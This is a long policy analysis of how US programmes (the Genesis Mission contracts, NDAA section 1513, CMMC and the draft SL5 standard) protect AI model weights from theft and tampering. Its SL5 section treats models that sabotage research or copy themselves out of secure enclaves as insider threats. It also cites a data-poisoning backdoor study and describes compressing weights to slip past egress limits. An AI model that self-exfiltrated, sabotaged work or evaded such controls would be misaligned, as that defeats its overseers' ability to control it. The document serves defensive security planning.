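The July video showed that outsiders will reach the models through hosted access. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*, partners log in through a single sign-on with an identity from their own institution. They then pick a model from a "Model Access Gateway" and generate a key, a string of characters that lets a program send requests. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that industry partners have pledged $2.5 billion in computing power, model access, tokens and other help. The pledge of access and tokens suggests that companies are mostly selling or donating use of their models rather than copies, but no public list shows who holds each model's weights.

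The single sign-on means researchers don't need a separate account at every laboratory, but it also makes the platform's security depend on how well each partner protects its logins. The department has chosen 278 teams from 342 institutions, and an attacker who takes over a researcher's account at any of these institutions may be able to generate a key. That would be unauthorised use of a hosted model, as in the Mythos case, and the department could end it by cancelling the key.

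#### The sample agreements

The most detailed public rules are in the Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), dated 2 July. An "other transaction" is a flexible federal contract that is neither a grant nor an ordinary purchase. Each team signs a main agreement with the department. A team working with a national laboratory can also sign a "bridge" agreement with the contractor that runs the lab, and a data use agreement that covers models.

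These are templates, and the parties can negotiate changes. They are supposed to sign their project agreements within 30 days after the main agreement takes effect, which leaves little time to design security measures from scratch.

In the templates, "AI artifacts" include model weights, datasets, code and prompts. The data use agreement requires security controls "commensurate with data/model sensitivity", and refers to NIST SP 800-53 and SP 800-171 for controlled data and to the laboratory's own policies. Each user gets only the access the work requires, and the parties log activity. The parties may use only cloud services they have approved in advance. The main agreement's flow-down term covers security and limits on foreign participation.

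This is a reasonable framework, but it leaves the difficult decisions to each pair of partners. The data use agreement does not set a RAND security level, an egress limit, a maximum number of copies or a rule on two-party authorisation. A partner must report a security incident "promptly", with no deadline in hours. Teams must also report a separate list of events to the department, including serious injuries, environmental violations and more than $50,000 in damage to government equipment. The list does not mention stolen weights, although a theft would probably qualify as an incident likely to attract media attention.

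One version of the bridge agreement has no data use agreement. Partners who sign it may not exchange proprietary information, and they agree to release what they create, including model weights, under an open-source licence. They have no reason to keep the finished weights secret, but they still have to protect them from tampering before release.

### What a university already faces

The Genesis terms add to rules that universities already follow for federal research.

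**Controlled information.** The current revision of NIST SP 800-171, the standard for protecting controlled unclassified information held outside government, has 97 security requirements. It may never apply to many Genesis projects, because the sample data use agreement bars each side from sending the other controlled or export-controlled data without written authorisation. Nor does it apply to an ordinary model's weights just because a laboratory supplied them. A university could therefore hold a valuable model on systems that meet only the vaguer duty to match security to sensitivity, while defence contractors face more specific duties.

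A 2021 presidential memorandum, NSPM-33, directs agencies to collect information about researchers' outside funding and foreign ties, and to require formal research-security programmes at institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money. The Genesis agreements implement the first requirement by making lead researchers and project managers disclose their funding and foreign connections and report most changes within 15 business days. The agreements also bar them from taking part in what US law calls a malign foreign talent recruitment programme. The department must approve any new lead researcher before that person starts.

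If the Department of Energy finds a risk, it can exclude someone, restrict access to data or end the agreement. The university cannot appeal the decision on this review. Unlike the department's first edition of 31 March, the July agreement includes a yearly list of everyone who works on the project.

These disclosures focus on the people who lead the research, so they may miss a system administrator who can copy the weights. The department can also require disclosures from others who contribute substantially to the research, but an administrator may not fit that description.

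**Foreign nationals.** The agreements exclude foreign organisations unless the department grants a waiver. They also bar any organisation that China, Russia, North Korea, Iran or Belarus owns or controls, and the department can add countries to this list by itself. They have no general ban on foreign researchers at American universities. However, anyone who is not a US citizen needs approval under the department's rules, chiefly Order 142.3B, to work at a laboratory, and may need further approval to see controlled models.

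**Export controls.** US law can require a licence to send controlled technology abroad or to show it to a foreign person in the United States, which counts as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department's rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons, but the Genesis agreements define a foreign national as anyone who is not a US citizen. An Indian postdoctoral researcher with a green card could therefore see a controlled file without an export licence but still need the Energy Department's approval to enter the laboratory.

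In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. That May, just before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. No general replacement rule covering weights appears to be public.

Even the withdrawn rule would not have covered many large models. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a 100-billion-parameter model would have reached the threshold only after training on about 170 trillion tokens.

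The older export rules still apply, so a university must establish what technology the weights contain, who will receive them and for what purpose. A model trained on controlled aerospace designs might reveal those designs. The Energy Department separately controls exports of nuclear energy technology, which matters because the largest Genesis project concerns nuclear power. A university may also need a licence to share otherwise ordinary technology with a sanctioned recipient or for use in weapons.

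The Commerce Department's rules generally do not cover published weights or the results of basic research that scientists intend to publish. The rules may still cover a private model that a laboratory lends those scientists as a research tool.

The government can also restrict access to particular models without a general rule on weights. In June 2026, for example, it required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access.

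### A university group fine-tunes a laboratory's model

Suppose a university group wants to fine-tune an unclassified 100-billion-parameter model for research on battery materials. A national laboratory holds the weights and has the right to share them. The group has a Genesis award and uses the sample data use agreement. At 16 bits per weight, the weights take up 200 GB and could be copied over a gigabit connection in about 27 minutes.

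Some duties apply no matter how the group gets access. Its leaders must make the required disclosures, everyone must do the work in the United States unless the department agrees otherwise, and the university must check export controls. The group must also record where its training data came from and keep logs detailed enough to reproduce the results. If the tuned model could help with tasks such as designing pathogens, both sides must test it for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

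| | Hosted access | Work inside the laboratory's environment | Transfer of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra duties for the group | Protect logins and keys; connect only from approved devices | Pass the site-access checks; follow the laboratory's computing and safety rules | Secure and log every system that holds the weights; get approval for any cloud service |
| Who can copy the original weights | The laboratory's administrators | The laboratory's administrators, and group members if their tools expose the file | The laboratory's administrators, the group, the university's administrators and perhaps a cloud host |
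| Who owns the tuned version | Negotiable, with room for dispute over who developed it | Negotiable, with room for dispute if laboratory staff help | Negotiable, though the group has the clearest claim to have developed it |
| What happens at the end | The laboratory cancels the keys and keeps the files | The laboratory closes the accounts, but files it approved for export stay with the group | The right to use the original ends, but the copies remain until somebody deletes them |

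#### Who owns the tuned weights

The sample agreement offers three choices:

- whoever develops the tuned weights owns them, subject to the original model's licence;
- the laboratory and the university own them jointly;
- the laboratory owns the architecture and training code, while the university owns the weights tuned for the task.

The group could own a fine-tuned model but lose the right to run it when the project ends. Fine-tuning the whole model produces another 200 GB file that contains most of what the original learned. Under the template, the right to use the original ends with the project unless the parties agree a separate licence.

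A separate clause offers two options for who may distribute the model. One lets the university deploy it within the United States, while the department and the laboratory withhold non-public material from most outsiders for two years. The other lets the department and the laboratory's contractor deploy the model, and the university may share it only with its own support contractors, under a confidentiality agreement.

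If the award includes creating a model, the sample terms also require the group to provide it to scientists through the American Science Cloud. GovCIO Media & Research's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* describes the cloud as a shared platform for models, data and computing across the national laboratories. The group should decide beforehand whether those scientists will use a hosted model or download the model file.

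For two years after the project, the template bars the group from giving its non-public results to a foreign-controlled organisation without the department's approval. For organisations controlled by a listed country, the restriction has no end date. Neither restriction applies to a free licence to the general public. The group could therefore need the department's approval to share the weights with one company in France, but not to publish them for everyone if the laboratory, the original licence and the export rules allow publication.

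#### Hosted access

For this to work, the laboratory has to offer a fine-tuning service as well as a gateway that answers prompts. The group uploads its training examples, the laboratory's computers adjust the weights, and the group queries the fine-tuned model through the same interface. The group never receives the original or fine-tuned weights, so nobody can steal them from the university.

This protection also makes the group dependent on the laboratory. Either side can end the bridge agreement with 30 days' notice. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the group could then lose access to the model mid-study, even if it owns the tuned weights.

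#### Work inside the laboratory

Direct access lets the group change the training method or examine the model's internal calculations. Members can visit the laboratory or log in remotely from approved devices. The laboratory can stop their work if they break its security rules, but it still has to make sure their research tools do not expose the full weights.

The group may not need to take a complete model out of the laboratory. It could train an adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes how the original model behaves. If the model is 200 GB and the adapter is 1 per cent of that size, the laboratory has only a 2 GB file to inspect before releasing it, which is easier. The adapter does little without the original model, so the laboratory keeps control of the more valuable part, but the group will need continued access to the original to use its adapter later.

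#### A copy at the university

A transfer makes sense if the group needs special equipment or has to run many long experiments that the laboratory cannot accommodate. It also creates the most work, because the university must decide which machines may hold the weights, limit who can read them and check where its automatic backups go.

The sample data use agreement ends the university's right to use the weights but does not require the university to delete or return them. The partners should add a list of every copy, a deletion date that covers backups, and written confirmation of deletion. An optional attachment already lists each model's owner and licence, so they could extend it to record where each copy is stored.

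Deletion also conflicts with the duty to keep enough records to reproduce the results, since nobody can repeat the fine-tuning without the original weights. The simplest solution is for the laboratory to keep those exact weights and the university to keep only the settings and logs.

### Whether everyone should meet the same strict rules

Uniform rules would help most where several universities hold the same model, since the least protected copy is the easiest to steal. The current template refers to each laboratory's policies, and the department has 17 national laboratories, so two universities could protect the same model in quite different ways. One standard would also save work by letting a university that collaborates with several laboratories build one secure system for all of them.

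The cost would fall hardest on small institutions. By July the department had allocated $250 million to its 278 teams, an average of about $900,000 each. Most probably receive less, since the largest project is worth $60 million. A large university can spread the cost of security staff and an isolated server over dozens of projects, but a small college may have only one project. Its researchers might not apply, even if they have the best idea for using the model.

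Strict vetting could also exclude foreign researchers even when no rule bans them. Students on temporary visas earn more than half of US doctorates in computer science, and a professor with a short project may choose someone who can start immediately over someone who must wait for approval. The department has good reason to look for undisclosed ties to foreign governments, but its mistakes are hard to correct if nobody can appeal its decisions.

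Basing the rules on who holds a copy of the weights would remove much of the conflict over cost. Anyone who takes a copy of a valuable model should meet the same demanding standard, whether a famous university or a small college. Someone who only sends prompts to a hosted model needs a well-protected login but not a secure data centre. Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, says the platform "levels the playing field", and hosted access could do that for a college that cannot afford its own secure system. It would help foreign researchers less, because vetting can delay their access even when they never receive the weights. The department could shorten those checks for models that are already public or pose little risk.

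Laboratories need money to offer this alternative because hosting outside researchers takes computers and staff. In late November 2026, Congress had not yet passed the mission's budget for fiscal year 2027. Both chambers had rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee's draft recommended at most about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices.

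## The US defence law on AI security: section 1513

The Energy Department's sample contracts let each pair of partners decide how well to protect a model. In section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law enacted on 18 December 2025, Congress told the Defense Department to write more definite rules for the AI it buys. The department must first write a security framework and then make its contractors follow it. As of late November 2026, no draft appears to be public, so contractors have no new duties yet.

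### What and whom the law covers

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), applies to AI systems that the department acquires and to every component used to develop and deploy them. The components that the framework must protect include model weights, source code, training data, evaluation software and details of the methods used to build the system.

The duties apply to anyone who has a contract or other agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host such a system. A cloud company that stores weights for the Pentagon would therefore have these duties. A subcontractor usually has an agreement only with another company, so the law does not apply to it directly.

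It is not entirely clear whether "acquired" includes hosted models, because a department that pays to send prompts to a model never receives the weights. Congress probably meant to include them, since the law covers companies that host such models. The framework will have to clarify this.

It must also address tampering, the theft or accidental exposure of systems and data, and supply-chain risks such as counterfeit parts and poisoned training data. Other required topics include staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The law mentions insider threats only in connection with the department's own workforce, so an engineer who steals weights from a contractor would come under theft. The list is not exhaustive, so the Pentagon could add insider rules for contractors.

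### Protection in proportion to risk

The Pentagon must match security to the harm that theft or tampering would do to national security or foreign policy. A program that sorts supply orders would need less protection than a model that can find unknown software flaws. For an open model, the framework could require protection against tampering but not theft.

The framework must prioritize the most capable systems, the ones that would most interest sophisticated attackers. The strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to" that of national security systems. In US law, the term "national security systems" covers government systems that handle classified information, and many that support intelligence work, military command or weapons.

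These systems can include both unclassified command systems and top-secret intelligence networks, which have much stronger protection. The top tier could therefore come close to RAND's SL5 or fall well short of it. Congress also asked the Pentagon to make any extra requirements apply to all its software where feasible, with some parts specific to highly capable AI. General rules would be easier to administer, but they may leave out measures that suit only very large files, such as egress limits.

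### How the duties would bind a contractor

The framework binds a company only once it becomes a contract term. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to amend its contracting rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), or "take other similar action". As far as feasible, the framework must also build on existing programmes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether defence contractors protect government information.

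The Pentagon created CMMC after self-reporting by contractors failed. From the end of 2017, contractors that held certain defence information had to meet NIST SP 800-171, but the Pentagon largely relied on them to report their own compliance. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors had not consistently put the required controls in place. CMMC added three levels and, for more sensitive work, outside checks.

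| CMMC level | Information it protects | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information: non-public information that the government provides, or that a contractor produces for it, under a contract | 15 basic measures | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | 110 requirements from an older revision of SP 800-171 | The contractor or an accredited outside assessor, depending on the contract, every three years |
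| 3 | CUI that the most capable attackers are likely to want | Level 2 plus 24 requirements from a companion standard, SP 800-172 | The Pentagon's own assessors, every three years |

At every level, a senior official must also affirm each year that the company still complies. A contractor that meets at least 80 per cent of the requirements at Level 2 or 3 can sometimes start work and fix the remaining gaps within 180 days. Under the schedule the Pentagon set in 2025, outside assessments at Level 2 became a normal contract condition on 10 November 2026, and Level 3 assessments follow a year later.

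Even CMMC Level 3 lacks some of the controls that matter most for weights. SP 800-172 includes two-party authorisation for sensitive operations, but the Pentagon did not select that control for CMMC. No level limits how much data can leave a system.

A more basic problem is that CMMC requirements depend on the kind of government information a company holds, so a commercial developer's own weights may not require certification at any level. To extend CMMC to weights, the Pentagon would have to make holding a covered model a reason for assessment in itself.

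### From a prime contractor to a university

Suppose the Army hires a company to build a tool that predicts when vehicles will need repairs. The company licenses a large commercial model and pays a university to fine-tune it. The Army's contract requires CMMC Level 2 with an outside assessment. The duty then passes down in this order:

1. The company, as prime contractor, works out what information the university needs.
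2. It puts the CMMC clause and the matching level into the subcontract. The university must already have that status when it signs. The company cannot look up the university's result in the Pentagon's database, so it has to ask for proof.
3. The university decides which machines will handle the information and has them assessed. It can limit the work by using a separate, closed-off system instead of the campus network.
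4. If the university passes part of the work to another laboratory, it must pass on the same duties.
5. If CUI is involved, the university reports a cyber incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours and gives the prime contractor the report's reference number.

The university's level depends on what it handles:

| What the university handles | CMMC level today |
|---|---|
| Army maintenance records that count as CUI | Level 2, checked by an outside assessor |
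| Non-public contract information but no CUI | Level 1, checked by the university |
| Only the commercial model's original weights | None, if they are neither kind of information |

Fine-tuning can lead to uneven protection. The university produces the tuned weights for the Army, so they are at least federal contract information unless the Army intends to publish them. If the model has memorised controlled records, the tuned weights may need Level 2 protection. Yet the university could keep the original weights, which are nearly as valuable, on an ordinary research server if their licence allowed it.

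Section 1513 does not mention subcontractors, so it could close this gap only if the Pentagon writes a flow-down term that covers the weights themselves. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many civilian agencies, already has a flow-down term, but it protects the data that the government puts into a model or gets out of it, rather than the weights. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes this clause, in force since 19 October, which makes suppliers of large language models pass certain duties to subcontractors that handle government data. A contractor can be responsible for meeting the clause even when another company controls the model.

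Universities have reason to take such terms seriously. In 2025 a research affiliate of Georgia Tech paid $875,000, without admitting liability, to settle claims that it had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in defence contracts and had submitted a false assessment score.

### What NIST's overlays would add

NIST is working on control overlays for AI systems. A control overlay adds to and changes an existing catalogue of security controls to suit one kind of system. These overlays build on SP 800-53, which already includes two-party authorisation and measures to prevent exfiltration. They would list the controls from that catalogue that an AI system needs, with guidance on applying them to assets such as weights and training data.

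In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper that proposed overlays for five situations: using generative AI, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, running a single AI agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. The overlay for developers would matter most for protecting model weights. In January 2026, NIST released an annotated outline for the predictive AI overlay, an early step towards a draft. NIST does not appear to have published a final version of any overlay.

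Overlays do not bind contractors by themselves, but a finished overlay could enter defence contracts through the section 1513 framework, which must draw on NIST's SP 800 series where feasible. The Pentagon would still have to adapt the overlay, because CMMC uses the shorter SP 800-171 rather than the full catalogue.

The Pentagon also has its own AI overlay. David McKeown, the Pentagon's chief information security officer, said in Federal News Network's *DoD CIO developing guidance for securing AI systems, data* (2024) that the overlay covered training data, inputs, outputs and models. He called it "a little bit more vague" than usual about how to secure them, but a start. Vague guidance is useful to an engineer who wants to do the job well, but an assessor needs requirements that a company can clearly pass or fail.

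### Progress since the law passed

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules, only for an update to Congress, which was due within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. An opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets*, noted that the date had passed but did not say whether Congress had received anything. The update does not appear to be public.

A companion provision set a firmer deadline, giving the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The policy must address threats such as tampering, hidden malicious code in model files, and model extraction. Section 1512 also required a report to Congress by 31 August on how well the department's current practices work. Neither the policy nor the report appears to be public. Contractors may learn little from either, since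 the policy governs the department and the report goes to two congressional committees.

A narrower Pentagon instruction on using AI to write software has been in effect since 8 September, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. For proprietary software, Pentagon offices may use only AI services that meet the department's AI security guide and have formal approval. Suppliers must promise not to train outside models on government data or prompts. The department can therefore attach security conditions to AI services, but MeriTalk does not connect these rules to section 1512.

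The history of CMMC suggests that section 1513 could take years to implement. *CMMC for AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, traces the programme to the NDAA for fiscal 2020 and notes that the rules became final only in autumn 2025. Many contractors were still unprepared. A similar delay would put binding rules for AI in the early 2030s, by which time developers would have replaced today's models many times. The Pentagon could move faster because CMMC's assessors and contract clauses already exist.

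The NDAA for fiscal 2027 could change the law in this area, but Congress had not passed it by mid-November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls its future uncertain, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers. The House Armed Services Committee's draft, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and flaws within the department, and a framework for deploying new models quickly. The draft also has a section 1513, but it concerns autonomous weapons and other AI that influences the use of force. The Senate's version, listed in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would write the Pentagon's existing research security programme into law.

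### Counting the cost of slower development

When the Pentagon writes its contract rules, it must weigh how much they would reduce security risks against how much they would slow AI development and deployment. It must also tailor the requirements narrowly to what each company does, so a firm that only stores encrypted weights might have fewer duties than the developer. Where feasible, it must compare competing requirements openly.

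Congress had good reasons to worry about cost. The Pentagon estimated that a small company would pay roughly $100,000 for an outside Level 2 assessment and the yearly affirmations that follow, on top of the cost of the security measures. The top tier could be far more burdensome. If protection "similar to" that of national security systems meant that everyone with access to the weights needed a security clearance, a developer would have to move most of its foreign researchers off the project, since the government rarely clears noncitizens. Some developers might therefore prefer not to sell to the Pentagon.

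The comparison is likely to favour speed even if the department makes it honestly, because a company can measure how many weeks a control delays its engineers, but nobody can count the thefts it prevented. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, also favours speed. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote the phrase "speed wins" from his January strategy memo. They expect the department to favour speed and urge Congress to check that the analysis accounts for serious risks such as tampering.

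The memo is weaker evidence than it looks, because its most striking line is about accepting the risk of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not quite behave as intended, and does not mention stolen weights. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, cybersecurity is one of the areas where Congress and the Pentagon seem to agree, because Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes using it securely.

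Speed is also a reason to protect weights. Suppose a theft would erase a one-year US lead, and a control cuts the chance of theft by 5 percentage points a year. On average, the control saves about 18 days of lead a year, so it is worthwhile if it slows development by less than that. This leaves out any harm the thief does with the model. Nobody can estimate the 5-point figure well, and a small change in it can reverse the result. An open analysis would at least show which figure the Pentagon had chosen.

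A later order aims to speed up deployment and may also lead the government to hold more model weights. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026) explains that President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, requires contract terms that prevent companies from disabling or materially changing an AI system that national security agencies rely on. A developer that hosts its own model can normally do both. The simplest way to remove that power is to give the government its own copy, but the developer would then also lose the ability to cut off an intruder.

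### What makes a security standard stick

Other industries have had decades to find out which security rules companies follow. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared US programmes that protect nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards and defence information. It found that the programmes worked less well when any of four elements was weak: a capable body in charge, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. Rules also gained acceptance when they were proportionate to the risk and when the industry had a say in them.

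The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects power plants and stages mock attacks on them at least every three years, so an operator cannot rely on a well-written plan alone. The federal programme for high-risk chemical sites also had inspectors and penalties, but Congress let its legal authority expire in July 2023 and the inspections stopped. In health care, regulators mostly investigate after a complaint or a breach, so a hospital with weak security may not hear from them until it has lost patients' data.

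Mitch and colleagues warn that politics shaped each programme, and they do not offer any as a model to copy. The evidence is also limited because AI lacks the history of accidents that helped regulators in other fields decide what to require.

Section 1513 calls for some of what the study recommends: proportionate rules, consultation with industry and universities, and a plan with milestones, funding and measures of progress. CMMC could supply the checks, but its assessors mainly know conventional security and would need training to judge whether a research tool exposes a model's full weights.

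Enforcement may be the weaker element. A company that fails to meet the requirements can lose defence work, and one that lies about its security can face a fraud claim. Losing that work would be disastrous for a traditional arms maker, but a frontier AI company sells mostly to ordinary customers, so a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million gives the government less power over it.

Mitch and colleagues compared a similar option, a purchasing rule under which developers must meet security standards before federal agencies can use their models, with a law that binds every high-risk developer. They rated the purchasing rule "medium" for both security and likely compliance, and the law "high" for both, though with the heaviest burden on industry. These ratings are the researchers' judgement, but the reasoning is sound, because a company that finds a purchasing rule too strict can decline to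 sell to the agencies.

### Copies that the law does not reach

A developer keeps copies of its weights for research, commercial customers and testing. Section 1513 covers the AI that the Pentagon acquires, along with its components. If a developer runs a separate copy for the military, it could argue that only that copy needs the stronger protection. The Pentagon could reply that the law covers the weights wherever they are, since a thief who takes the commercial copy gets the same weights. The text supports either reading, and whoever writes the framework could choose the narrower one to save money.

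Section 1513 clearly does not cover some copies of models. A developer's next model is not covered until the Pentagon acquires it, though it may be more valuable to a thief than any model on sale. The copy of OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos is part of an arrangement with the Energy Department, which has its own rules for partners. A developer with no Pentagon agreement has no duties under the section, however capable its models are. Anthropic, for example, was not among the eight companies that signed new agreements with the Pentagon in May 2026.

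Section 6601 of the same law directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The guidance would be voluntary, and any developer could use it, not only contractors.

Two senators want the Pentagon to learn more about its suppliers' security. On 29 September, Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601, which would apply to companies that have at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and either spend heavily on AI research or use a model from a company that does. In October, Banks wrote to Hegseth about insiders who might steal weights or plant backdoors, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. He cited Linwei Ding's conviction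 for economic espionage, although a judge had overturned that part of the verdict in August.

According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), these companies would have to describe how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of weights, and recertify the information at least every 90 days. They would also have to report significant security incidents, and would have 72 hours to report anything that poses an acute national security risk. The reports would cover the security of a company's models in general, so they could reveal weaknesses in copies the Pentagon never bought. But the bill, which is still in committee, would not set a minimum level of protection for those copies.

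## The draft SL5 standard for AI data centres

No draft of the Pentagon's framework appears to be public, but a private group has drafted requirements for RAND's SL5, the security level meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the buildings, chips, networks and staff rules that an AI company would need. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, is voluntary and incomplete.

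### Who wrote the draft, and for whom

People working with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that started in March 2025, wrote the draft standard. In *Security*, a conference talk that May, Thiergart (2025) put the group's size at about 40 people. By the time of the draft, its technical side alone had 100, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The draft thanks senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), but notes that they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

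The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 into effect within six months of choosing to. It does not expect them to adopt SL5 now.

The draft's threat model is OC5, RAND's strongest class of attacker. It is written mainly for a company close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to gain more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them. This assumption matters because the draft requires those models to be cut off from the internet, which a company that depends on online customers could hardly accept.

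The company decides which models need SL5 protection. The draft covers those models' weights, inputs and outputs, along with research that would help a rival build something similar. It aims to prevent both theft and sabotage. It treats a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the secure environment as a kind of insider, but leaves measures specific to that threat to a later version.

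The draft standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53 that adds guidance or settings to 43 controls in ten families. It is not a NIST publication, and NIST's own AI overlays are a separate project. However, NIST (2026) included talks on the SL5 overlay and on a RAND standard for SL3 in the agenda for a workshop on AI data-centre security.

A company could meet all 43 controls and still fall short of SL5. Most of the remaining measures will come from existing baselines, chiefly the Pentagon's Impact Level 6, which covers cloud systems that hold secret information. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet mapped those measures to SL5.

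### What takes longest to build

Version 0.1 concentrates on work that a company must plan years ahead: building facilities, obtaining suitable hardware, and developing a vetted workforce. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US think tank IAPS, argues that now is an especially important time to address data centre security because operators are building data centres at an unprecedented rate.

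#### Buildings

The draft requires every system that can reach protected information to sit in a Red Zone. The construction rules come from Intelligence Community Directive 705, which governs the rooms where US officials handle highly sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that blocks sound. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. The draft bans phones, cameras, microphones and all wireless equipment, and allows windows only where a safety code requires them.

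Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that can reveal what it is processing. The draft therefore requires shielding around the whole Red Zone and, for the machines that process the weights, shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power. Even encrypted traffic from those machines must travel through hardened, alarmed conduits when it leaves the Red Zone.

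A company worried only about theft of weights and encryption keys may apply fewer of the intelligence rules than one that also fears sabotage. In either case, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the building. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

#### Chips

In an ordinary server, the main processor controls the AI chips, so an attacker who takes over the processor may be able to read the data on the chips. At SL5, each AI chip must control access to its own memory, encrypt its traffic with other chips and refuse to run unsigned code. It must also protect its data from someone who physically opens the chip.

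Chips on sale do not yet do all of this. According to the draft, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depends on a protected area of the main processor. Existing products also lack a defence against what the draft calls composition attacks, in which an intruder runs several approved operations in an order that leaks data. The chip could check that operations follow an approved sequence, or the company could combine them into larger programs and verify each as a whole. The second approach needs no help from the chip maker but is harder to program.

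Designers have to include security features before a chip goes into production, so a company that wants chips with these features in 2029 needs to talk to its suppliers years earlier.

#### Suppliers and outside data

The company must keep an inventory of its suppliers, inspect critical parts for tampering and test a sample of AI chips before accepting them. Security duties extend to subcontractors, and the company must look into its suppliers' own suppliers.

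Training data is handled similarly because it can also carry an attack. All outside data waits in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and people review at least a sample of what the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that today's best screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an Anthropic study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Isolating the network does not solve this problem, because the company itself brings the data in.

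#### Staff

The draft standard assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. All employees fill in a private version of the US government's security clearance form, and for the top two levels there are also interviews with the employee and referees. Employees at the third level must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the fourth must give notice of travel, and custodians also face restrictions after they leave the job.

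Only custodians may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present. Operations on weights need two-party authorisation, with at least one custodian taking part.

The company rescreens custodians every 13 months. RAND's interval for people with sensitive access at SL3 is six months, although custodians also face intensive monitoring between checks.

### A closed network with enclaves inside it

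The SL5 network has no outside connections. It can link several sites, but traffic between them must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic.

Within this network, the weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", which are separate, isolated groups of machines, each in a single facility. These are different from the secure enclaves on chips. Training, fine-tuning, answering questions and studying a model's internals all happen inside the Weight Enclaves. They run only programs that staff have tested and signed, and interactive coding is banned inside them, so researchers cannot try out a few lines of code on the weights and revise the code on the spot, as many now do. RAND's SL3 would have allowed free use of the weights inside an isolated room.

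Elsewhere on the network, people and AI models can run experiments without a full human review of the code, in confined machines that have no direct access to the weights.

Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. This egress limit is the last defence, and it still works if an attacker has gained control of the software inside unnoticed. It relies on the weights being much larger than the outputs the company needs to send out. Anything above the limit has to leave on encrypted drives, which bypass it.

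### What an egress limit can and cannot do

A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each fills 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Transferring it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. The draft does not give a figure for the bandwidth limit, because the right one depends on the size of the model and the minimum time the company wants a theft to take.

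*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains the appeal of such a limit. If only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. However, a thief can still do a lot with a small amount of data.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* points out that a thief can compress a model much further than a company would for normal use, because the thief can repair the damage later with more training. The researchers compressed a small model from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 and retrained it. Its score on a standard knowledge test fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the trillion-parameter model would take up about 144 GB, and sending it at 1 megabit per second would take 13 days instead of 93.

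The evidence for heavier compression is weaker. At 0.58 bits per parameter, the same model scored 48.4 per cent. A larger model fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent at about 1.5 bits, though the researchers retrained it much less. They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, since they did not fully test the model's abilities.

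Making weights harder to compress hardly helped. Special training raised the cost of compression by 3 to 10 per cent.

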